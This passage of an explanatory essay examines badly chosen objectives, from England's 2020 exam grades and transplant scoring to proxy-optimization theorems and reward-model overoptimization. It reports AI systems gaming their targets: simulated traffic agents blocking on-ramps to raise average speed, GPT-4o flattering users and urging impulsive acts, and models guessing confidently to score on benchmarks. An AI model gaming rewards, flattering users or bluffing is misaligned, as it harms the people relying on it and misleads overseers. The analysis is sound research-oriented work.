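Taylor's explanation was that the task was impossible. He agreed with an MP's suggestion that the mistake was cancelling the exams, and said Ofqual had warned from the start that statistical prediction might not be accurate enough. Ofqual's first choice had been to hold socially distanced exams, and its second was to delay them. Williamson then cancelled the exams without consulting Ofqual further.

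The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in the UK, reached a similar view in its 2021 review of the models used in all four nations. It concluded that it was always going to be extremely difficult for a model-based approach to command public confidence. It also held that this confidence depends on the whole process, starting with the decision to use a model, and not only on technical quality and good communication.

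Taylor's example of 1,000 students helps separate the errors that were unavoidable from those that came from a choice. If only the exam would reveal who has a bad day, no method can avoid the roughly 200 errors that come from giving every student an A. Matching the exam's grade totals adds about 120 more, even with a perfectly designed model. These numbers can't be applied directly to 2020, because real students differ from one another and a good ranking reduces the errors. But they show why the lack of exams is only part of the explanation.

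Ofqual had suggested to ministers that schools might issue a teacher's certificate instead of an imitation exam grade. Universities would have had to decide how far to trust it, and some schools would have been more generous than others. But the certificate would not have been presented as equivalent to a 2019 A-level, so Ofqual would not have needed to lower anyone's grade to maintain that equivalence. No method could have produced grades that were as fair to individuals as exam grades and also had the usual distribution.

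### Was the objective wrong?

There is a good case for the objective Williamson chose. Taylor told the House of Commons Education Committee that standardized grades depended less on how generously a student's school had graded and protected the following year's candidates. The High Court had accepted a similar argument in the GCSE English case, where it allowed Ofqual to put consistency between cohorts ahead of consistency within a cohort.

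In 2012, however, students had produced work, so the target for the cohort determined where the grade boundary fell, and each student's marks determined which side of it she was on. In 2020, without exams, individual grades depended largely on the target and the school's past results. The objective was defensible for setting a boundary, but it was a poor one for deciding individual grades.

Keeping to the usual grade distribution also conflicted with Ofqual's other aims. The first of the five aims in its interim report was to give students the grades they would most likely have achieved. For Taylor's 1,000 students, that means 1,000 As, but the usual distribution allows only 800. No formula can satisfy both aims. Ofqual could choose only how far to miss each one, and it gave much more weight to the distribution.

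Duong thought there should have been a public debate about where to compromise between limiting grade inflation and limiting injustice to individuals, and a safety net for students the compromise failed. He blamed Ofqual and the education department for insisting on one extreme and then switching abruptly to the other. His diagnosis seems to me the most convincing. The lack of exams made some injustice unavoidable, and weaknesses in the design added to it, but the decision to hold so strictly to the grade distribution determined how much of the uncertainty individual students had to bear.

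Williamson shares responsibility for that decision with Ofqual, which tied each class's grades to its school's record and so denied the chemist an A*.

### How faithful was the implementation?

If Ofqual's first aim was the specified objective, then 2020 is partly a case of a system that failed at its task. Even when it used rankings from the real exams, the model gave about four in ten students the wrong grade.

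But the exam boards could not apply a written aim directly, so they ran a formula that had targets for the share of each grade in each class and for the national total. The results came close to these targets wherever Ofqual intended them to. Among students with GCSE records, the share of grades at A or above was 0.4 percentage points above the national prediction in maths, 0.6 in sociology and 1.3 in history. In music it was 17.5 points above, because Ofqual had exempted most music classes from statistical adjustment.

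The implementation therefore followed the formula and largely met the minister's request for a familiar national profile of grades. But the intended goal also included giving individual students accurate grades, and Ofqual's tests had shown before results day how often the formula would fail to do so. Ofqual judged that level of accuracy acceptable because ordinary marking is also inconsistent and because the errors favoured no particular group. Neither reason addressed whether a student would accept a wrong grade that she could not have changed through her own work.

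## Why stronger optimization can make a bad objective worse

The target for England's 2020 grades left out accurate grades for individual students, which its principals also wanted. Most specified objectives leave something out, and many do little harm. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when such an omission must eventually make the principal worse off, no matter how well the optimization begins.

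In this model, the state of the world consists of L attributes, and utility, the principal's overall valuation, rises whenever any of them rises. The principal cannot write down all L attributes, so the agent's objective is a proxy that includes only some of them and rises with each one it includes. Resources are limited, and every attribute uses some, so the agent can't increase all of them indefinitely. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The agent changes the world gradually, always within the resource limit, until the proxy is as high as it can go.

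The first theorem is that if this process settles at some state, every unmentioned attribute is at its floor in that state. Suppose an unmentioned attribute, b, were still above its floor. Reducing b slightly would free some resources, which the agent could spend on an attribute the proxy does mention. This would raise the proxy, which includes the gain but not the loss, so the process could not have settled yet. The agent reduces b because b uses resources, and it need not be hostile to b to do so.

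### Early success

Suppose the principal values two attributes, a and b, and utility is √a + √b. Neither attribute can fall below zero, and resources limit their sum to 100. The proxy includes only a, and both attributes start at 36.

| a (the proxy) | b | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 36 | 12.0 |
| 64 | 36 | 14.0 |
| 84 | 16 | 13.2 |
| 95 | 5 | 12.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

At the start, 28 units of resources are unused. If the agent uses these first, a rises to 64 and b stays the same. After that, each extra unit of a takes a unit from b. At first, each exchange lowers utility slightly, because a unit of a adds about 0.06 and a unit of b about 0.08. The loss grows with each exchange, and at the end the agent gives up the last unit of b, which is worth 1, for a gain of 0.05.

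When a reached 64, the proxy had risen by 78% and utility was close to 14.14, the highest possible value. An agent with a complete objective could have produced the same improvement while resources were idle, so an observer could not have told from these early results which of the two objectives the agent had.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a similar example with four attributes of a system that recommends online content: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The designers include the first two in the proxy because they are easier to measure. As the system optimizes this proxy, utility rises, levels off and then falls below its starting point. The same eventually happens if the proxy contains any other pair.

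### When the loss has no limit

Driving an attribute to its floor isn't always disastrous. In the example, utility stops falling at 10 because b can't go below zero. A second theorem gives two conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. The first is that, for any level of utility, the feasible states at least that good form a *compact* set, which here means they don't extend to infinity. Loosely, a large enough change to the world in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. The second is that at least one unmentioned attribute has a low enough floor.

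Suppose b can fall below zero, like a bank balance, and each unit below zero lowers utility by 1. The agent can now reach a = 110 and b = −10, where utility is about 0.5, and then a = 200 and b = −100, where utility is about −86. When both conditions hold, no optimization algorithm prevents the eventual loss.

The first condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility it adds per unit of resources. Under some technical assumptions, the condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. The agent then keeps increasing attributes the principal already has plenty of by reducing those that have become scarce.

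Values may not trade off in this way. If utility were a + b, the agent would raise utility from 72 to 100 and could then exchange b for a forever without changing the total. Omitting b from the objective would be harmless because the principal would accept either attribute in place of the other.

The model also assumes that reducing b always frees resources for a. This assumption fails when an attribute left out of the objective helps to produce one that is included. A factory manager told to maximize output, for example, has good reason to keep the machines in repair, because neglecting them lowers output. The exception seriously limits the theorem, since many things that people value are also useful for pursuing other goals. But the agent has reason to preserve only as much of such an attribute as is useful, and only until it finds a substitute.

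### Two remedies within the model

One remedy is to stop the agent from changing the unmentioned attributes. In the example, if b is held at 36, a can rise only to 64, so the agent stops exactly where utility peaks. Any gain in the proxy is then also a gain in utility. But the agent has to leave every unmentioned attribute alone, and the principal left them out because nobody could list them all. Researchers have tried penalizing changes to the world in general, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard to do robustly.

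The other remedy is to update the objective during use. At (64, 36), b matters more per unit of resources, so the principal can switch the proxy to b until the two attributes are equal at (50, 50). In general, the principal includes in the proxy the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resources and changes the list as the world changes.

This works only if the agent never wastes resources. An agent that destroyed a large amount of *b* for a tiny gain in *a* could do great harm before the first update, and the best guaranteed result then comes from switching it off immediately. The agent must also move slowly enough for people to react, and not interfere when they change its objective. If the principal can combine both remedies, the process converges on the best feasible state.

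### Objectives that leave nothing out

Even if a careful designer includes every important attribute in a proxy, the proxy can still be simpler than what people value. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports the philosopher Neth's objection that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had considered only proxies with missing attributes.

Cross and colleagues studied proxies that include every attribute people care about but weight them wrongly. In their example, the objective of a restaurant's AI agent includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and the agent has accurate data on each. It can buy cheap ingredients and serve more people, or buy expensive ones and serve fewer, more satisfied customers. Some proxies that rise with both attributes are highest when the agent gives up satisfaction completely. The researchers prove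 that an agent can end up at any point where improving one attribute means reducing another, including the point people like least. A complete list of attributes therefore protects people only if every such point is acceptable.

The loss from a wrong weight depends on the available trade-offs. Suppose people value 2a + b and the agent maximizes a + 2b. If the limit is a + b ≤ 100, the agent chooses (0, 100), which is worth 100 to people, half of the 200 they could have had. If the limit is a² + b² ≤ 100, the last gains in b require giving up large amounts of a, so the agent chooses a mixture worth 17.9 out of a possible 22.4, a loss of about a fifth.

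Testing may not reveal the problem. Cross and colleagues imagine an agent that controls two railway switches with four possible combinations of settings. The agent values three of the combinations as people do, but it gives the highest value to the fourth, in which two trains crash. A tester who sampled combinations at random would find agreement 75% of the time. With 20 switches there are more than a million combinations, and an agent that was wrong about only one could agree with people more than 99.9999% of the time and still choose the crash. Random testing is unlikely to find such a rare error, but an optimizer can reach it because it looks for the highest-valued state, however rare that state is.

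These proofs show that dangerous proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs don't show how likely training is to produce one. They also acknowledge that their construction for continuous worlds, which adds a narrow spike of value at the worst state, is not very natural. The objection that real proxies cover enough could therefore still be right about what is likely, but high average agreement is weak evidence for it.

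### How much information a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to measure how much a designer would have to specify. They consider *consequentialist* objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about. The designer fixes the objective, and then the agent learns how the world works and picks the policy that scores best.

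Their definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. The first is the best result from a policy chosen with no knowledge of the world or of the designer's wishes. For example, a robot with random settings falls over and does neither good nor harm. The second is the result when a fully capable agent optimizes an objective unrelated to the designer's wishes, which they expect to be far worse. A catastrophe is any result below a chosen safety threshold between the two, so the danger in this picture comes from competence.

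Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information about the designer's wishes that a safe objective must contain:

information in bits ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is the greatest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over the ways the world might turn out to be. If p is small, a designer who identifies one safe outcome has achieved little, because it will probably be unattainable. The objective needs a long list of alternatives, roughly 1/p of them. D measures how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome. If v is the safety threshold and q is, roughly, the result of optimizing an unrelated objective, then:

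D = v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂[(1 − v)/(1 − q)]

With v = 0.5 and q = 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the objective needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That is a lot to write by hand but small compared with AI training data. Marklund and colleagues suppose that specifying one outcome takes terabytes, so their figure for a coding agent is far larger, at millions or billions of terabytes. D can be that large only if safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare. This may be true if an outcome is a complete record of everything the agent will ever observe, since nearly all possible records are gibberish.

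But the theorem also assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of every other, so knowing that one record is good doesn't help to judge a nearly identical one, which is not how people judge outcomes. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by grouping outcomes into cells, with the same value for every outcome in a cell and independent values across cells. Marklund and colleagues argue that this barely reduces the information required, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. If attainability instead varied independently within large cells, a capable agent could nearly always reach some outcome in a given cell. The factor 1/p would then fall towards 1, and most of that information would be unnecessary. The claim that virtually any fixed objective leads to catastrophe therefore depends heavily on whether similar outcomes are attainable together,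 which the paper leaves for future work.

The paper's conclusion about limiting capability depends less on these assumptions. Marklund and colleagues add a penalty for moving away from the uninformed policies, so that the agent optimizes less strongly. They prove that, however little information the designer can supply, some combination of objective and penalty strength beats the uninformed baseline. The only condition is that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. This result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law", guarantees that a suitable level of capability exists but doesn't show the designer how to find it. Limiting capability also means losing whatever a stronger agent could have achieved with a good objective.

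The theorems concern an agent that optimizes while in use. Developers often train a system for a limited time and then deploy it with its settings frozen, and Marklund and colleagues leave open the question of when such a system is safe.

### When a correlated proxy stays safe

Designers usually choose a proxy because it has correlated with what they want. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a correlation in existing data does not show that maximizing the proxy will maximize the goal, but also that stronger optimization does not always do harm. Several recent results help identify when it does.

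Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) treats the measure, or proxy, as the goal plus an error, and optimization as selecting only cases where the proxy exceeds a rising threshold. If the goal and the error are independent and both follow normal distributions, the average goal among the selected cases rises in proportion to the threshold. With a variance of 4 for the goal and 1 for the error, raising an already high threshold by one point raises that average by about 0.8 points. The correlation between proxy and goal among the selected cases fades to zero as the threshold rises, but selection still helps, so a vanishing correlation does not prove harm.

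The result changes if the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extremely large errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. The highest scores then mostly reflect enormous errors. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, large errors also tend to occur where the goal is low, and the average goal falls towards its minimum of zero as the threshold rises. For one error distribution, doubling an already high threshold cuts the average goal to a quarter. A designer would need to know how the error behaves in extreme cases, which ordinary data rarely contain.

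Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start instead from a *base policy*, a familiar way of behaving under which the proxy and the goal have a correlation of r. They prove a lower limit on how much the goal improves when an agent optimizes the proxy:

gain in goal ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are measured in standard deviations under the base policy, and χ² measures how far the new behaviour has moved from the old. If r is 0.8, the proxy gains 1 standard deviation and χ² is 1, the goal must improve by at least 0.5. If χ² is 4 instead, the lower limit on the goal's gain is negative, so the same proxy gain no longer guarantees that the goal improves.

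They then tested this in simulations, including one of motorway traffic in which the goal was to reduce total commuting time and the proxy was average speed. Under normal driving the two go together. Agents trained only on speed made their cars block the on-ramps, which let the traffic already on the motorway flow freely while everyone else waited. In a simulation of diabetes treatment the proxy gave priority to the cost of insulin, and in one of a pandemic it left out the political cost of restrictions. For a chatbot, a large AI model's scores served as the goal and a smaller model's as the proxy. The table shows how well each approach did on the goal, with higher numbers better:

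| Simulation | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy, staying close to base policy | Trained on the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |

Optimizing the proxy without restraint was worse than the base policy in every case, and staying close to the base policy was better. Restraint also limited the gains in the pandemic results, where the restrained agent achieved only a small part of the possible improvement. Results also depend on how closeness is measured. In the diabetes simulation, penalizing changes in single decisions did slightly worse than the base policy, while penalizing changes in the situations that the agent reached was successful. Giving slightly less insulin each time barely changes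 any single decision, but it can leave the patient with dangerous glucose levels.

These figures show restraint in a favourable light, because Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the penalty strength that did best on the true goal. A designer who could measure that goal well enough to choose the penalty this way would have less need of a proxy.

Staying close to familiar behaviour also works badly when the proxy's worst error is about something familiar. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows this with two proxies in a small model whose true quality can be calculated exactly. The first proxy overrates bad outputs that are initially rare. When a flexible method optimizes it, true quality rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then falls to 0.40, while a more restricted method ends at 0.60. The second proxy overrates an output that is already common, and optimizing it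 with the restricted method can lower true quality to 0.04.

### Stopping early

In the two-attribute example, an agent that stopped at (64, 36) would have done almost as well as possible. Real developers do limit optimization, so the theorems about its eventual outcome may never apply, but in practice it is hard to know when to stop.

Chatbot developers commonly train a *reward model* on people's choices between pairs of responses, then optimize the chatbot to score well on it. In 2023 Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that true quality first rises with this optimization and later stalls or falls. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same pattern in methods that train on the choices directly and in those that pick the best-scoring of several responses.

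Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the stopping point depends on the amount of data. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the distance that the optimized system may move from the original, they find that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to:

√(the smaller of log M and K)

More optimization helps until K reaches about log M. Beyond that, the comparisons can't support further gains, and the agent risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

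They tested the role of M with a large reward model standing in for human judgment. They trained smaller reward models on up to 300,000 pairs of responses labelled by the large one. For each of 128 new prompts, a small model chose the best of up to 8,192 responses. The formula explained between 95% and 99% of the variation in peak quality across different amounts of data. It also implies that a 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises the achievable gain by only about 40%.

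When the proxy's errors come from limited data, a developer can therefore plan how strongly to optimize. The rule doesn't cover an omission that all the labels share. If the large model ignored something people care about, more of its labels would teach the small models to ignore it too, and the measured quality would keep rising.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because that would require a mathematical description of the true goal. They conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a firm limit on optimization, for instance by stopping early enough to leave a safety margin. But without knowing the breaking point, nobody knows how large the margin should be. Their argument also doesn't hold for every system, because people can often recognize a worse result without having a formula for it, as anyone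 stuck on a blocked on-ramp could. In those cases, checking results during use can show when to stop, if the harm becomes visible while people can still reverse it.

### How far exam grading fits the model

England's 2020 grades fit the first part of the model well. The national distribution of grades was the mentioned attribute, and the accuracy of individual students' grades was largely unmentioned. Information about students was the scarce resource, because there was no exam to provide more.

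Taylor's example of 1,000 students who each have an 80% chance of an A shows the trade-off. If a grader gives k of them a B at random, the expected number of correct grades is:

0.8 × (1,000 − k) + 0.2 × k = 800 − 0.6k

Each B, up to the 200th, brings the number of As closer to the usual total and reduces the expected number of correct grades by 0.6. A principal who valued both the usual distribution and correct grades might have stopped partway, but the target covered only the distribution, so there was no reason to stop.

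The theorem about floors doesn't apply here, because it requires a proxy that always rewards having more of the attribute it mentions, and a target distribution can only be matched. Once k reaches 200, making more grades wrong doesn't improve the match, so accuracy does not fall to zero. The target doesn't protect accuracy either, since a lottery that gave the right number of As to students of very different ability would match the distribution just as well. The 2020 grades were more accurate than a lottery because Ofqual built teachers' rankings and earlier results into the formula.

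A larger difference is that Ofqual's fixed formula did not search over actions in the world, so a faster computer would have produced the same grades. An agent that had the same target and could act freely might have reached it in other ways, such as by persuading schools to withdraw their weakest students. The events of 2020 therefore provide no evidence that harm grows with the strength of optimization.

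The grading case shows a limit of the second remedy, updating the objective during use. That remedy works when the system moves in small steps and people can correct it after each one. Ofqual issued a whole cohort's A-level grades in one morning, and universities had already begun to act on them by the time the government changed the objective four days later.

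## AI systems that met the wrong target

Ofqual's staff wrote their own formula, whereas developers of AI systems more often choose a target and let a program find a rule that predicts it or scores best on it. A mistake in the target can therefore end up in rules that nobody wrote. The systems below range from a conventional statistical model for allocating livers to the language models behind ChatGPT. All of them did well, at least in part, on their targets but produced unwelcome results, and the target was more to blame in some cases than in others.

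### Health costs in place of health needs

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so many health systems use commercial software to choose patients. By industry estimates in 2019, such tools scored about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one of the most widely used tools in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). Outsiders rarely see more than the results of such a product, but these researchers had the scores, the data used to calculate them and the patients' later medical records.

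The software used a year of insurance claims to predict how much each patient would cost. Its stated goal was to find patients with complex health needs. The health systems wanted to help the patients who would benefit most, and assumed that these were the patients with the greatest needs. Need was therefore a proxy for benefit, and the software used cost as a proxy for need.

The sample came from one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015 and included 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. A score above the 97th percentile automatically marked a patient for the programme. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The score did work as a prediction of cost, as Black and White patients with the same score went on to have about the same costs.

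Both findings can be true because the hospital's patients did not all receive the same care for the same illness. Across the sample, Black patients averaged 1.9 active chronic conditions and cost $8,442 a year, while White patients averaged 1.2 and cost $7,540. That is roughly $4,400 per condition for Black patients and $6,300 for White patients. Black patients also made fewer outpatient visits and nearly twice as many emergency visits. Kusner and Loftus attribute the lower spending to racism that had kept Black patients from treatment, in a commentary reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.

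Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a programme without the gap. They compared the White patient just above the cut-off with the Black patient just below it. If the Black patient had more chronic conditions, they swapped the two, and they repeated this until the patients on either side of the cut-off were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those selected for extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

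That second figure describes a hypothetical selection, and actually changing the target had a smaller effect. When the researchers trained their own predictors, Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% by predicted cost and 26.7% of the top 3% by predicted number of active chronic conditions. The researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, which found the same problem in its national data on about 3.7 million patients. Together they tried a target that combined health with cost, and the excess illness among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%.

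The gap appears to come from the target rather than from poor data. The cost records were accurate, and more of them would have improved the predictions of cost but left the gap the same. The best evidence comes from the retrained predictors, for which the researchers kept the same patients and inputs and changed only the target.

This case meets the three-part test for a badly chosen objective more clearly than any other here. The score predicted cost well, it did so by ordinary means, and the manufacturer worked on a different target after seeing the result. An insurer that wanted only to forecast next year's spending would have had little reason to complain about the score.

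### Five years of a patient's life

Before 2018, the UK offered donated livers to transplant centres by region, and each centre gave priority to the patients who needed one most. A national scheme now calculates a *Transplant Benefit Score* for most patients on the waiting list each time a liver becomes available, and offers the liver to the patient with the highest score. Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, describe the two statistical models behind it, which use past patients' records to predict survival on the waiting list and survival after a transplant. The score is the difference:

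score = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant

The idea is to give each liver to the person whose life it would extend the most. But as Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, both predictions stop at five years. Two invented patients show the effect:

| | Aged 30 | Aged 60 |
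|---|---|---|
| Years alive in the next five, with a transplant | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Years alive in the next five, without one | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| **Gain within five years (the score)** | **1.5** | **2.5** |
| Total years left, with a transplant | 35 | 15 |
| Total years left, without one | 4 | 2.5 |
| **Gain over a lifetime** | **31** | **12.5** |

The liver goes to the 60-year-old, who would gain 12.5 years from it, although the 30-year-old would gain 31. The score counts only 2.5 of the older patient's extra years and 1.5 of the younger patient's.

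The first row of the table is realistic. About 85% of transplant patients survive for five years, so most groups can expect to live about 4.5 of those years. If that number is nearly the same for everyone, the score is roughly 4.5 minus expected survival without a transplant, and the scheme ranks patients by how soon they would otherwise die. Younger patients tend to survive longer without a transplant, so they rank lower. Predicting survival after the transplant had been the main argument for replacing the old system, but these predictions made little difference to the ranking.

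The developers chose five years because data for that period "were readily available" and data from longer follow-up were not. In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group told officials that the cap would understate how much younger patients would benefit. In 2023 the *Financial Times* quoted Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, as saying that nobody under 45 could score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. These patients were in much the same position as the best chemistry student in a class of twenty in 2020, who could not get a provisional A* whatever her teachers thought of her.

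The scheme also did some good. Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, report that livers moved from younger patients to older ones after the score was introduced. They also report that death rates became equal across the age range and that fewer people died in the short term while waiting. Someone who thinks a transplant list should give every patient the same chance of staying alive could call this a success.

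A lifetime horizon would not settle the matter either. The 60-year-old in the table can gain at most 15 years from a transplant, so a lifetime score would rank him below the 30-year-old even if he had a week to live. Older patients could then make the reverse of Trivedi's complaint. Better data would show how many years each patient could gain, but somebody would still have to decide how to weigh those years against an early death.

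The score also had a separate fault, a plain modelling error. Some of its predictions were wrong, so the system missed its own five-year target. Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, drew attention to results that made no medical sense. Changing a patient's record from no cancer to cancer, with everything else the same, raised the predicted survival without a transplant and so lowered the score. During the scheme's first three years, patients with cancer rarely received livers through it. The developers had fitted separate models to patients with and without cancer, using data from different sources, and Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the two groups differed in other ways.

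A reply in the *Lancet* defended the score. According to a reader who cites it in response to Narayanan and colleagues, the reply argued that young people with cancer often have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. Their low priority may therefore have been partly justified, but this does not explain why a cancer diagnosis should increase a patient's predicted survival.

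A 2022 revision corrected the bias against cancer patients but kept the five-year cap. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, has also tested updated estimates for the models and found no consistent trend within or between the cancer and non-cancer groups. New estimates would not lengthen the five-year horizon. In 2024 Narayanan and colleagues suggested collecting longer follow-up data, constraining the scheme so that recipients' ages match what society thinks is fair, or removing age from the calculation. They like the last option least because they think removing a sensitive input rarely fixes a bad target.

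The liver score fits the definition only in part. Its five-year cap was a proxy that left out most of what some patients stood to gain, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about incomplete objectives. But the score did not reliably achieve even the capped objective before 2022, and its principal has not clearly rejected the result. Poor data and a bad objective are also hard to separate here, because the horizon was kept short due to missing data.

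### Ratings from ChatGPT's users

OpenAI trains its chatbots partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes highly scored kinds of response more common. The signals cover things such as whether a response is correct, safe and liked by users. For an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025, the company added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

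The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company attributed this to the combined effect of the update's changes, which had weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

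This can happen even when every signal is still in place. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest response to a question about a reckless plan scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings get 10% of the weight, the honest response wins by 0.77 to 0.63. If they get 40%, the flattering one wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The ranking switches when ratings get one third of the weight, although the responses themselves are unchanged. This is closer to the wrongly weighted objectives that Cross and colleagues studied than to an objective with something missing.

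OpenAI's pre-launch checks mostly looked good. Automated behaviour tests found nothing alarming, but none of the ones used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because the numbers were positive.

OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday the company had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the update had relied too much on short-term feedback and that the company would give long-term satisfaction more weight. Long-term satisfaction is a better proxy, but it is still a proxy, because a user can be satisfied with bad advice for a long time.

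OpenAI blames much of the problem on weak testing, which explains how a flattering model reached the public, but the flattery itself came from training. The two faults were connected because the trial with users judged the model partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the company had just added to the reward. A model that had learned to collect approval was therefore likely to pass.

It is less certain how much the ratings contributed. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each change "may have played a part". OpenAI did not report training the same model without the ratings, which would have tested their effect directly.

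Later models did better on OpenAI's own test of sycophancy. According to the system card for GPT-5, which the company released in August 2025, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, where lower is better. Other companies' models were sycophantic too. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in October 2025 that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than other people did. Participants in their experiments also rated the sycophantic responses as better, which is a good reason to expect more sycophancy from any model rewarded for high ratings.

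The case fits the definition fairly well, and OpenAI rejected the result within days, but it is unclear how much of the result this particular reward produced. One could argue that the model used forbidden means, because the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, discourages sycophancy. But such a rule affects a model's behaviour only if training enforces it, and here the training probably rewarded sycophancy.

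### A reward for goblins

A stranger case has better evidence about its cause. From November 2025, users and staff noticed that OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors. The word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's responses after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the pattern to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. The designers meant the reward to encourage playful language, but it favoured such language when it mentioned creatures.

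The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses. OpenAI also compared pairs of outputs for the same task, one with a creature word and one without. The Nerdy reward tended to score the version with the creature word higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update included no such direct test of what the reward favoured.

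Within the Nerdy personality, the case is a clear and nearly harmless example of a badly chosen objective, but it is less clear elsewhere. The reward applied only to Nerdy responses, yet goblins became more common in other responses at nearly the same relative rate. Training had spread the habit beyond the Nerdy personality, and OpenAI may have spread it further by using the models' own outputs as examples in later training. The fault in those other responses was in how the model generalized. A perfect Nerdy reward would have made that generalization harmless but would not have prevented it.

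OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then and kept using those words. The company had to add an instruction to its coding tool not to mention goblins.

### Marks for guessing

Language models sometimes state falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call *hallucination*. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare a model that does this with a student who bluffs in an exam. If a right answer earns one mark and a wrong answer or a blank earns none, a student whose answer has probability q of being right can expect q marks for it. However small q is, guessing never scores worse on average than admitting ignorance. A model that guesses someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a mark, but no chance if it answers "I don't know".

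Developers compare models on *benchmarks*, standard sets of questions, and most benchmarks use this marking rule. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave some, but its guidelines suggested that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives results for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The last two columns add up the marks per 100 questions if each wrong answer loses one mark or three:

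| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Marks, 1 off per error | Marks, 3 off per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 | −56 |

o4-mini scores slightly higher when only right answers count, although it was wrong nearly three times as often as the other model. With either penalty, it scores far lower, and neither model would have beaten one that scored zero by answering "I don't know" to every question.

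Marking can explain only part of why language models hallucinate. The models first learn by predicting the next word in a large body of text, and Kalai and colleagues prove that this stage produces errors even if the text contains none. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could use to work them out. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has completed only this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Marking is one reason why further training has not removed these errors.

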